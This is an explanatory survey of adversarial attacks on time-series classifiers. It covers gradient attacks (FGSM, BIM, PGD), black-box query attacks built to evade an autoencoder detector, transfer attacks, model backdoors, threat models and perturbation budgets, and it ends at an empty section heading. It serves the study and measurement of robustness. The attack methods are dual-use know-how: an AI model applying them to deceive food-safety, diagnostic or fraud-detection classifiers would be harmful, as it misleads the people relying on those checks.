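# Adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers: threat models, white-box attacks and how robustness is measured

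## What is a time-series classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

A time-series classifier is a model that maps a sequence of measurements to one of a fixed set of labels. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives the medical example of a model trained on electrocardiograms of healthy people and heart patients to label new recordings. Other classifiers label data from motion sensors, engine recordings, starlight or electricity use. An adversarial attack adds a small, deliberately computed change to a series so that the model assigns a wrong label, even though the heart or engine that was recorded has not changed.

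Most attack methods come from research on images. Much of that research also applies to time series, because a series is in some respects an image with one fewer dimension, but some of it doesn't, such as how the numbers are scaled.

### Series, labels and a dataset of coffee

A univariate time series of length T is an ordered list of T real numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_T). A multivariate series records d quantities at every step, so each entry is a vector of d numbers. For a three-axis accelerometer, d = 3. A dataset pairs many series with labels from a fixed set of classes, and the task is to use those pairs to learn a function f that labels new series correctly. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2024) point out in *Bake off redux*, a large comparison of classifiers, that the index can be something other than time, such as a sound frequency or a position along the outline of an object in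 a picture.

Coffee, a small dataset common in this literature, has no time axis either. It contains 56 infrared spectra of freeze-dried coffee, 29 of arabica and 27 of robusta according to the Quadram Institute's *Example Datasets for Download*. Each spectrum has 286 points, one per infrared frequency. The documentation of pyts, a Python package for time-series classification, gives the usual split of 28 series for training and 28 for testing, and mentions food safety and quality assurance as uses.

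A machine can easily tell Arabica from Robusta. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, list Coffee among twelve "solved" datasets, on which at least one algorithm makes no mistakes. But an accurate classifier can still be fooled. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, took a spectrum that a deep network correctly labelled Robusta and added a small perturbation, which changed the network's label to Arabica. Arabica is the more valuable bean, so they suggest that someone could use such a change to deceive a food-control test.

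### The UCR archive and z-normalisation

Coffee belongs to the UCR archive, the standard public collection of univariate classification datasets. Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, released it in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew to 45, then to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The same researchers have enlarged its multivariate counterpart, the UEA archive, from 30 problems to 133. The univariate datasets vary widely in size and series length. *TimePoint* (2025), a paper on aligning series, lists 16 training series for DiatomSizeReduction and 8,926 for ElectricDevices. Each series in CinCECGTorso, a set of electrocardiograms, has 1,639 points, while those in ItalyPowerDemand have 24, the fewest among the 85 datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked.

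The archive divides each dataset into fixed training and test sets, which makes results reproducible but coarse on small datasets. Coffee has only 28 test series, so one more or one fewer correct classification changes accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Researchers also often report results on only a subset of the archive, which Dau and colleagues show can be badly misleading. They invented a "new" distance measure that discards the first quarter of every series. It beats ordinary Euclidean distance on a selection of 20 datasets they chose, but over all 85 datasets it wins on 19 and loses or draws on 66. Their warning concerns accuracy, but results for an attack or a defence tested on a handful of datasets deserve the same suspicion.

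Most series in the archive are z-normalised, meaning that the archivists subtracted each series' mean and divided by its standard deviation, leaving a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dau and colleagues explain why with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who may or may not be holding a gun. The raw heights change if the camera zooms in or the actor wears higher heels, but the normalised shape stays the same. For the datasets added in 2018, however, they supplied raw values where they could. Some people who train networks normalise with a single mean and standard deviation taken from the whole training set, which preserves differences of level between series. The choice determines the units of an attacker's changes. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation on a z-normalised series, but on a raw series it may be enormous or smaller than the rounding error.

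### From a series to a loss, and back to the series

A neural classifier ends in one number per class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the largest of them determines the label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The cross-entropy loss J is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Here it is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is, so the loss is much larger when the model is confident in the wrong class.

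Training computes the derivative of this loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative with respect to the input. This derivative is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, a list of T numbers whose t-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as xₜ increases. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all T entries in one backward pass. For Coffee, the gradient has 286 entries. The sign of each entry shows which way to move that point to raise the loss, and its size shows how strongly a small change would affect the loss.

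For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient is the sum over classes of (pₖ − yₖ)·∇ₓzₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When the model is correct and almost certain, every pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, and so is the gradient. This can happen even if a modest change to the series would flip the label, so a small gradient is poor evidence that a model is robust.

### The networks that researchers attack

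Nearly all the targets are convolutional networks. A convolution uses a kernel, or filter, which is a short list of l weights. The network lays the filter over the start of the series, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and moves one step along:

Mᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ·xᵢ₊ⱼ, with j running from 0 to l − 1

Middlehurst and colleagues illustrate convolution with the filter [−1, 0, 1], which subtracts the first point of each three-point window from the last. On the series 0, 1, 3, 3, 2 it produces 3, 2, −1. The output is positive where the series rises across the window and negative where it falls. An attacker who lowers the first point of a window by ε and raises the last by ε increases that window's output by 2ε. A real layer has dozens of filters, whose weights come from training. It outputs a multivariate series with one channel per filter, which the next layer convolves.

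*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) introduced the two designs that attackers have used most. The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers, with 128 filters of length 8, 256 of length 5 and 128 of length 3. Each convolution is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs, and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Global average pooling then averages each of the last layer's 128 channels over the whole length of the series, and a linear layer turns the 128 averages into logits. The FCN had the lowest or joint-lowest error on 18 of the 44 UCR datasets tested, more than any of the ten other methods.

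The classifier ends with an average over time and a weighted sum, so each logit is a sum of contributions from single time steps. Wang and colleagues use this to map which stretch of a series supports a label. It also helps an attacker, because small changes at many time steps add up in the logit and no single value has to change much.

Their residual network (ResNet) is deeper and stacks three blocks of three convolutions each, again with filters of length 8, 5 and 3, before the same pooling and linear layer. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct route back to the early layers. The shortcuts were meant to make deep networks trainable, but they also help carry the gradient back to the input, where the attacker wants it.

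The temporal convolutional network (TCN) came from work on sequences in general, such as music and text. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, built it from causal convolutions, in which the output at step s depends only on step s and earlier ones. They also made the filters dilated, with gaps between the points that a filter touches:

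F(s) = Σᵢ f(i)·x₍ₛ₋d·ᵢ₎

Here f(i) are the filter's weights and d, the dilation, is the spacing, which usually doubles from layer to layer. Three layers with filters of length 3 and spacings of 1, 2 and 4 cover 15 time steps, compared with 7 without dilation. A TCN produces an output at every step, so a classifier needs one more stage to produce a single label. A natural choice is to use the output at the last step, because in a causal network only that output can depend on the whole series.

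*InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem of reach with longer filters, applying several lengths side by side in each module. A "bottleneck" of 32 filters of length 1 first condenses the incoming channels, and three sets of 32 filters, of length 10, 20 and 40, then run in parallel over the result. A fourth branch takes the maximum in a sliding window. The designers included it to make the model "invariant to small perturbations", but they had natural variation in mind, and this choice does not guard against perturbations computed to fool the model. The four outputs form 128 channels. The network stacks six of these modules, with shortcuts after every three, followed by global average pooling and a softmax layer.

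Ismail Fawaz and colleagues measure a network's reach by its receptive field, the stretch of input that one output value depends on. For undilated filters, it is 1 plus the sum of (filter length − 1) over the layers. This gives 14 points for the FCN, 40 for the ResNet and 235 for six Inception modules along their longest filters. The 235 points cover most of a Coffee spectrum.

The accuracy of a single Inception network varies a good deal from one training run to the next. InceptionTime is therefore an ensemble that equally averages the probabilities from five networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. An average of differentiable functions is differentiable, so the ensemble has an input gradient just as a single network does, though it takes about five times as much computation.

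Random-kernel classifiers such as ROCKET and its fast variant MiniRocket apply thousands of convolutions with untrained weights and pass summary statistics of the outputs to a linear classifier. One of those statistics, the proportion of positive values (PPV), has no useful gradient because it is computed by counting how often an output exceeds a threshold.

### A definition of an adversarial example

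Take a series x that the classifier labels correctly, f(x) = y. The series x + r is an adversarial example if

f(x + r) ≠ y and ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε

where r is the perturbation and ε the attack budget. The subscript p stands for the norm, the way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single point, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A perturbation that moves each of Coffee's 286 points by 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of about 1.7, so a budget means little until one knows the norm.

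The definition relies on an unstated assumption that y is still the correct label for x + r. This is safe enough for the coffee example, since editing a spectrum does not change the bean. In general, the bound on r has to justify the assumption, and how well it does so depends on the data.

One can also look for the smallest perturbation, r, that changes the label. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give both versions of the problem. They call the search for the smallest r "box-constrained", a term from work on images, where every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Their formula sets no such bounds, and a z-normalised series has no natural ones. Unless the attacker adds limits based on knowledge of the sensor, only the budget restricts the values.

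### From images to series

Battista Biggio and others published gradient-based attacks on machine-learning models in 2012 and 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended this work to deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen label. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 only reduced it to 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. Networks with a different architecture or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

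*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a small adversarial change can do what large random noise cannot. If the output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its contributions mostly cancel. With Coffee's 286 points, an ε of 0.1 and an average weight of 0.1, the shift is 2.86, enough to overturn the example logits of 2 and 0 above. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them, and uses the idea to derive the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs just one gradient. The argument also suggests that short series should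 be harder to attack than long ones at the same ε.

An early attack on time series targeted the nearest-neighbour classifier, an older kind of model that gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. It often measures similarity by dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows stretching and shifting in time. The classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures* (Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues, 2018) instead took gradients from a smoothed version of the model, and treated the attack as a trade-off between distorting the series and the chance of fooling the classifier. According to Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, the attack was tested on a single simulated dataset.

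The larger studies followed in early 2019, within about a month of each other. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked a DTW nearest-neighbour classifier and an FCN on 42 UCR datasets. To obtain gradients for the DTW classifier, they trained a "student" network to imitate its predictions, an early use of a surrogate model in this field. They then trained another network to turn a series and its input gradient into an adversarial version, and found both classifiers susceptible on all 42 datasets. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied FGSM and its iterated form, the basic iterative method (BIM), to a ResNet on all 85 datasets of the 2015 archive. Both groups presented their work as a first, which was not entirely right in either case, because Oregi's group had already attacked a time-series classifier and Karim's group had attacked a deep one before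 Ismail Fawaz's did.

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, extended the student-network method to multivariate series and succeeded on all 18 datasets they tried. *GENADA* (2026), which trains a generator to produce adversarial series, still lists FGSM, its iterated form and the closely related projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard gradient-based baselines.

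## What is the attacker assumed to know, control and want?

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they can change and what outcome they want. FGSM, BIM and PGD need the classifier's gradients, so using them assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model. Papers on time series often omit parts of the threat model, including details that affect the results.

### Knowledge, goal, scope and timing

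*Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (Rathore, Basak and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goal and by the scope of the perturbation. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis by Kroll (2025), adopts this taxonomy and treats each axis as a scale that allows intermediate cases.

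A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit series and see the model's output. If the output includes probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one point at a time and measuring how the loss changes. This is harder when the model returns only a label, because most small changes leave the label the same. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. They lack the weights but might know the architecture or have some data from the same source as the training data.

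An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label and maximises J(x + r, y), the loss for the correct label y. A targeted attacker wants a particular label ỹ and minimises J(x + r, ỹ). The two goals are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in Coffee, but with more classes some wrong labels can be much more useful to the attacker than others. For example, the UCR dataset Beef contains spectra of pure beef and of beef adulterated with heart, tripe, kidney or liver, and a seller trying to hide adulteration would need the label "pure". Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reduced their ResNet's accuracy on Beef by 56.7% with FGSM and 66.7% with BIM, but their attacks were untargeted, so these figures include any sample whose label moved from one adulterant to another.

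Scope is whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for every series or finds one universal perturbation that fools the model on as many series as possible. A universal perturbation is usually less effective, but the attacker can prepare it before the series exists. The one in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) is also time-invariant, which helps an attacker who doesn't know when the recording will start. Kroll found a universal perturbation without gradients, using differential evolution. This method keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by how many labels it changes on a small set of series, and recombines the candidates over many generations. Of the three self-supervised models in the thesis, Series2Vec was especially vulnerable to this attack.

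In addition to these axes, the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, includes the stage of learning at which an attack takes place. A test-time attack, which NIST calls evasion, changes the series but not the model. A backdoor attack changes the model so that it behaves normally unless a series contains a trigger pattern chosen by the attacker.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the attacker can modify a stored model, without access to its training data. The attacker takes an unrelated dataset, uses targeted PGD to turn its series into examples of every class, and continues training the model on these, with and without the trigger. Across eight UCR datasets and four architectures, a fixed trigger produced the attacker's label 86.3% of the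 time, while average accuracy on clean series fell from 81.8% to 73.9%.

Some of those successes mean little. For one network on Coffee, clean accuracy fell from 100% to 53.6% (15 of the 28 test series), which is what a model would score by assigning every spectrum to the same class. Such a model gives the attacker's label with or without a trigger, and its owner would soon notice.

### Which label, and where in the pipeline?

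To compute the gradient for a test-time attack, the attacker needs a label for the loss, either the true one or the one the model predicts. Kroll's gradient attacks use the true label. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the test labels, so they had to use the model's prediction. The two labels differ only when the model misclassifies a series, and an attack that pushes the model away from its prediction can then correct the error.

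Suppose a two-class model labels 80 of 100 test series correctly, and an attack can flip any prediction. If the attacker uses the model's predictions as labels, the attack makes the 80 right answers wrong and the 20 wrong answers right, so accuracy drops to 20%. If the attacker uses the true labels, the 20 errors stay as they are and accuracy drops to 0%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21% on Ham, a dataset for separating Spanish from French dry-cured hams. This looks very much like an attack that used the model's predictions as labels and flipped nearly all of them.

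The same effect may help explain why DiatomSizeReduction was the only one of the 85 datasets on which their attacks did not lower accuracy. The ResNet classified only 30% of it correctly before the attacks, so most perturbations pushed a series away from a label that was already wrong. Real attackers often know the true class of their own goods, so it is more natural to assume that they use the true label.

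The attack's position in the processing chain matters too. Experimenters typically load series that are already z-normalised, add r and pass the sum straight to the model. A deployed system might instead receive raw measurements and normalise them after the attacker has changed them. Take the four-point series (−1, −1, 1, 1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the attacker change each point by up to 0.1. Normalising the altered series again changes the perturbation:

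| Perturbation the attacker adds | Perturbation that reaches the model |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.052, −0.051, −0.001, −0.001) |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.104, −0.095, 0.095, −0.104) |

For small changes to a z-normalised series of length T, the perturbation that survives is approximately

r − r̄ − x·(Σₜ xₜrₜ)/T

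where r̄ is the average of r. Normalisation removes any overall shift and any stretching of the series. The single-point change loses half its size and spills over onto the next point, while the zigzag survives and even ends up slightly over budget. An attacker who knows about the normalisation can include it in the gradient calculation, because it is differentiable. An experimenter who leaves it out may credit an attack with perturbations that a real system would cancel.

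Windowing also constrains the attacker. A system that monitors a continuous signal cuts it into windows, and if these overlap, the same measurement appears in several series at different positions, so the attacker can't give it a different value in each. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) offers a sensible check for a deployed classifier. It converts each candidate back into a raw signal and counts it as adversarial only if the change is permissible in that signal and the deployed classifier's prediction changes. It reports the resulting accuracy beside the accuracy from the attack software.

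### Who could carry out such an attack?

Coda and colleagues observe that attacks are easy when the attacker can edit a model's input directly, and much harder in the real world. The scenarios Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use to motivate their work vary a good deal in how directly the attacker can edit the input.

Their coffee supplier delivers beans, and presumably the testing laboratory records the spectrum. The supplier would have to get into the laboratory's instrument or files to add a computed perturbation to the spectrum's 286 values, or persuade the laboratory to accept spectra from outside. Treating the beans with an additive would also alter the spectrum, but only in that additive's pattern, so the supplier could not choose the change at each point. Knowledge is easier to get than access, since a supplier with a similar spectrometer and some samples could train a classifier and attack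 that. But a supplier who can edit the file could more simply paste in the spectrum of some genuine Arabica. A small perturbation is worth computing only if something, such as a repeat test, limits how far the file can depart from the real measurement.

A carmaker that wants to hide an engine fault has much more control, because it chooses the sensors and the software that processes their readings. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compare this scenario to "dieselgate", in which several carmakers were suspected of using special emission controls during laboratory tests. Their example dataset is FordA, where each series has 500 measurements of engine noise and a label for whether a certain symptom is present. FGSM reduced accuracy on it by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%. If the carmaker also wrote the diagnostic classifier, it would have white-box access but wouldn't need adversarial examples, since it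 could change the classifier's answer directly. The attack makes more sense if a regulator or an independent garage runs the classifier, but then the carmaker may well not have the weights.

The household with a smart meter wants to hide which appliances it uses, so the attacker here is protecting its own privacy. In SmallKitchenAppliances, each series covers a day in 720 readings, and the classifier has to recognise a kettle, a microwave or a toaster. FGSM reduced accuracy by 38.4% and BIM by 57%. A household can't normally edit its meter's readings, but it can raise them by switching on other devices, or raise or lower them with a battery. It has no access to the classifier or its predictions. It also has to act during the day, whereas FGSM needs the complete series before it can compute a gradient. A universal perturbation would avoid this problem because it can be prepared in advance.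 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also acknowledge that meters typically record consumption hourly, which gives a far coarser series than the one they attacked.

### The realism objection and BlackTreeS

None of these people would obviously have both the weights and a reason to attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that white-box access is unrealistic, because attackers of real time-series applications see only the predictions. Its example is a lending platform that judges applicants by their transaction history. An applicant can alter recent transactions and try several times, but has no access to the network. The altered series is also meant to get past a detector, in this case an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reconstruct normal series and flags those it reconstructs badly.

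Their attack, BlackTreeS, changes only a few time steps. It divides the series into regions, adds a small constant to each region in turn and measures how much the loss changes. It keeps the regions with the largest effect, divides each of them into four, and continues down to single time steps. For each step it has selected, it then estimates the derivative by changing one value alone:

∂J/∂xₜ ≈ [J(x + η·eₜ) − J(x)] / η

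Here η is a small number, and eₜ is 1 at step t and 0 elsewhere. BlackTreeS uses these estimates to change the selected steps, 20 per round by default. It repeats the whole procedure until the model gives the target label, no influential steps remain or the number of altered positions passes 100. The formula requires the loss, and therefore the probability of the target label, so a service that returned only a label would block the attack in this form.

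Ding and colleagues tested targeted attacks with ε = 0.3 on five networks: two recurrent, two convolutional and one based on self-attention. On UWave, a dataset with eight classes and 88 test series, the averages over the five networks were:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Reached the target label | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | exact gradients | 25.9% | 68.6% |
| PGD | exact gradients | 41.6% | 59.8% |
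| Surrogate model | gradients of an imitation | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| NES | gradients estimated from queries | 6.8% | 100.0% |
| SPSA | gradients estimated from queries | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoZOOM | gradients estimated from queries | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | gradients estimated from queries | 57.5% | 14.3% |

BlackTreeS succeeded more often on the other two datasets, 70.3% of the time on Climate and 93.8% on Eye, with detection rates of 21.0% and 22.0%. When Ding and colleagues picked the time steps at random instead, success on UWave fell to 27.5% and detection rose to 49.8%. The low detection rates are for an autoencoder that the attack was meant to evade, and a detector that looks for isolated jumps might do better.

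The success rates are harder to interpret. On the plain convolutional network, SPSA, which estimates the gradient, reached 98.9%, while PGD, which uses the exact gradient, reached only 58.0%. Knowing the exact gradient shouldn't make an attack less successful, so PGD probably ran with too few steps or steps of the wrong size. The two attacks may also have had different perturbation budgets, because the BlackTreeS algorithm as printed limits each gradient estimate to ±ε but not the accumulated change.

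Ding and colleagues blame inaccurate gradient estimates for the poor results of earlier black-box methods on recurrent networks. Inaccurate estimates can't fully explain those results, because PGD with exact gradients succeeded on only 22.7% of series against their bidirectional recurrent network, compared with 26.1% for BlackTreeS.

### Worst cases and transfer

The usual defence of white-box testing is that it measures the worst case, but this holds only for the best possible attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can by running the model and ignoring the weights, so at the same budget the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one. PGD's 41.6% on UWave, however, is clearly not the worst case for those networks. Another reason to test with white-box attacks is that keeping a model secret is a fragile protection. Dong and colleagues assume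 an attacker who can overwrite a model in a repository, and anyone who can do that can probably read it.

White-box results may also matter to attackers who don't have the weights, because perturbations computed on one network often fool another. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving an FCN series perturbed using their ResNet's gradients. The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM. The ResNet's accuracy had fallen by 43.2% and 56.9%, so FGSM kept almost nine-tenths of its effect and BIM three-quarters. They described this as a black-box attack, but an outsider could not count on having the target's training sets or a similar network. The ResNet and FCN were trained on the same sets and have the same filter lengths and final pooling.

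More recent results are mostly weaker. Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, trained five networks to tell line events, generator events and oscillations from normal operation, using 1,204 recordings from 40 sensors in the western US power grid. Attacks that used a network's own gradients succeeded against it 86% to 100% of the time. When attacks made on one network were tried on another, the average success rate over all 20 pairings was about 20% for FGSM, 27% for DeepFool and 16% for C&W. The last two look for a very small change that alters the label. Cheng and colleagues say that rates for images can exceed 60%.

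Individual pairings ranged from 6.8% to 64.4%. The highest figure came from using ResNet-18 to attack ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, with DeepFool. In the opposite direction, the figure was only 28.8%, so attacks may transfer well in only one direction even between closely related networks. These networks, too, shared their training data.

The attack in Ding and colleagues' experiments was harder because the surrogate had to learn from the target's predictions and the perturbation had to produce one particular label out of eight. It succeeded on 33.0% of series for the plain convolutional network but on only 2.3% for the bidirectional recurrent one.

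Kroll came closer to an outsider's position in another way, by training the surrogate on separate data. But that data was only 15% of each UCR training set, which for DiatomSizeReduction means two or three series. With so few series, poor transfer may only reflect a poor surrogate.

*GENADA* (2026) describes its learned attack as suitable for black-box use because the generator still works when its architecture differs from the target's. But the basic version trains that generator with the target's gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access at least once. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports successful transfer between independently trained transformers, but states that this falls short of a full black-box attack.

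Even weak transfer can help an attacker who can also query the target. Cheng and colleagues added a surrogate's gradient, with a weight that shrinks at every step, to the gradient they estimated from queries. They used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and allowed up to 1,000 queries per series. The success rate against DenseNet-121 rose from 28.6% with queries alone to 36.2%. Against ResNet-50 it rose from 42.7% to 63.4%, and the average number of queries fell from 715 to 404.

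## How large a change is the attacker allowed to make?

Most time-series studies limit the attacker's changes with a norm taken from image research, often with the same value of ε, but neither means quite the same thing on a time series.

### Four norms

For a perturbation r = (r₁, …, r_T), a budget usually limits one of these quantities:

‖r‖∞ = maxₜ |rₜ|

‖r‖₂ = √(Σₜ rₜ²)

‖r‖₁ = Σₜ |rₜ|

‖r‖₀ = the number of steps t at which rₜ ≠ 0

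On a plot, an L-infinity budget is a band around the curve, ε above it and ε below, and the altered series may take any path inside the band. L2 and L1 budgets limit the total amount of change and let the attacker choose how to distribute it across the series. Large changes at single points use up relatively more of an L2 budget than of an L1 budget. Moving one point by 0.4 uses as much of an L2 budget as moving 16 points by 0.1 each, but only as much of an L1 budget as moving four points by 0.1 each. An L0 budget limits how many points change but not by how much, so the plot shows a few altered points, possibly as tall spikes.

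These three perturbations of a 24-point series have the same L2 norm:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at all 24 points | 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 0.245 at four points | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 4 |
| 0.49 at one point | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |

The single spike is the largest of the three in L-infinity and the smallest in L1 and L0.

Kroll used an L-infinity budget, as did Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an L1 budget of 1, meaning that all the changes can sum to at most 1. Spread evenly over the 286 points of a Coffee spectrum, that is 0.0035 per point. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a sum of 28.6 on the same spectrum. It therefore allows a much larger total change despite being the smaller number, although only the L1 budget would let a single point move by 1.

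An L0 limit makes little sense alone, because one enormous spike would satisfy it. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), which studies forecasting models rather than classifiers, combines it with an L-infinity limit, so the attacker may alter a given fraction of the time steps, each by no more than ε.

### What ε = 0.1 means after z-normalisation

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 heuristically, following work on images. Image pixels usually lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the way from black to white. On a z-normalised series, it is a tenth of a standard deviation at every point. The spectra in Coffee run from roughly −2 to 2, a range about 40 times ε.

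A change of a tenth of a standard deviation matters more in some parts of a series than in others. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) describes the electricity dataset ACSF1 as long idle periods broken by rare bursts of high consumption. Suppose a series is 0 except at 1% of its points, where it has height h. Its standard deviation is about h/10, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about h/100 at any point. This is tiny compared with a burst, but it lets the attacker add any pattern up to that height to the idle periods, which were completely flat.

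The L-infinity budget also limits the L2 norm. If no point moves by more than ε, then

‖r‖₂² = Σₜ rₜ² ≤ T·ε², so ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε√T

For a series of n points, the L2 norm of the perturbation reaches its limit of ε√n when every point moves by the full ε, as FGSM does wherever the gradient isn't zero. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.49 for the 24 points of ItalyPowerDemand and 2.24 for the 500 points of FordA.

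The perturbation's L2 norm can reach 10% of the series' own norm in both datasets. Each series has mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared values add up to T and its L2 norm is √T, which is 4.90 for ItalyPowerDemand and 22.36 for FordA. The largest allowed perturbation has norm ε√T, which is over four times as large for FordA, but its ratio to the series' norm is ε in both cases.

This ratio makes a vaguer definition more concrete. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) requires only that ‖r‖² be much smaller than ‖x‖², and Kroll uses a similar condition. At ε = 0.1, ‖r‖² is at most 1% of ‖x‖², which is a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels.

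### Equal numbers, unequal budgets

On FordA, an L2 budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each point by only 0.0045 if the change is spread evenly, while an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows 22 times as much at every point. The L2 attack is therefore much easier to withstand. Kroll complains that studies use different norms and values of ε from 0.05 to 0.3, which makes their models hard to compare.

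ε√T is the smallest L2 budget that covers every perturbation allowed by an L-infinity budget of ε, but it also covers many others. On FordA, an attacker with an L2 budget of 2.24 could use all of it on one point and move that point by more than two standard deviations. Robustness to every L2 perturbation up to ε√T therefore guarantees robustness to every L-infinity perturbation up to ε, but robustness to every L-infinity perturbation up to ε guarantees robustness to L2 perturbations only up to ε.

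Some of the 43 datasets added to the archive in 2018 contain raw data, which causes worse problems. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018), the guide that comes with the data, plots one raw example from each class of PLAID, a set of recordings from household appliances. One example stays between 0 and 0.02, while another needs an axis from −100 to 300. A budget of 0.1 is five times the full height of the first plot and 1/4,000 of the height of the second.

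It is hard to find out which datasets are raw. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* used 85 datasets and had to normalise nine of them. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) used 112 and found only two that were not normalised. These counts conflict, because both studies left out datasets with missing values or unequal lengths, so the nine should have been among the 112. Anyone running an attack on the whole archive should therefore compute each series' mean and standard deviation.

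Scaling the budget to each series is a sensible remedy if ε is multiplied by the standard deviation, which keeps the budget the same size relative to the series whatever the units. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* multiplies ε by the variance instead. This makes no difference on a z-normalised series, whose variance is 1. On a raw series with a standard deviation of 10, an ε of 0.1 becomes a budget of 10, which is one standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same ε becomes a budget of 0.001, which is a hundredth of a standard deviation. Converting the readings from kilowatts to watts would make the budget a thousand times larger relative to the series.

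A budget can also be based on the sensor's noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* models measurement noise as Gaussian and gives each channel its own L-infinity budget in the signal's units, such as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. Longer recordings need a larger multiple. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of single readings, but if the noise is independent from step to step, only 26% of 500-point recordings stay within that range throughout. Four standard deviations would cover 97% of them. Such a budget has a physical meaning that ε = 0.1 lacks, because it can be used to test whether a disturbance no larger than ordinary noise could change the classifier's answer. The test doesn't measure what a deliberate attacker could do, since an attacker need not stay within the noise.

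### Why short series are harder to attack

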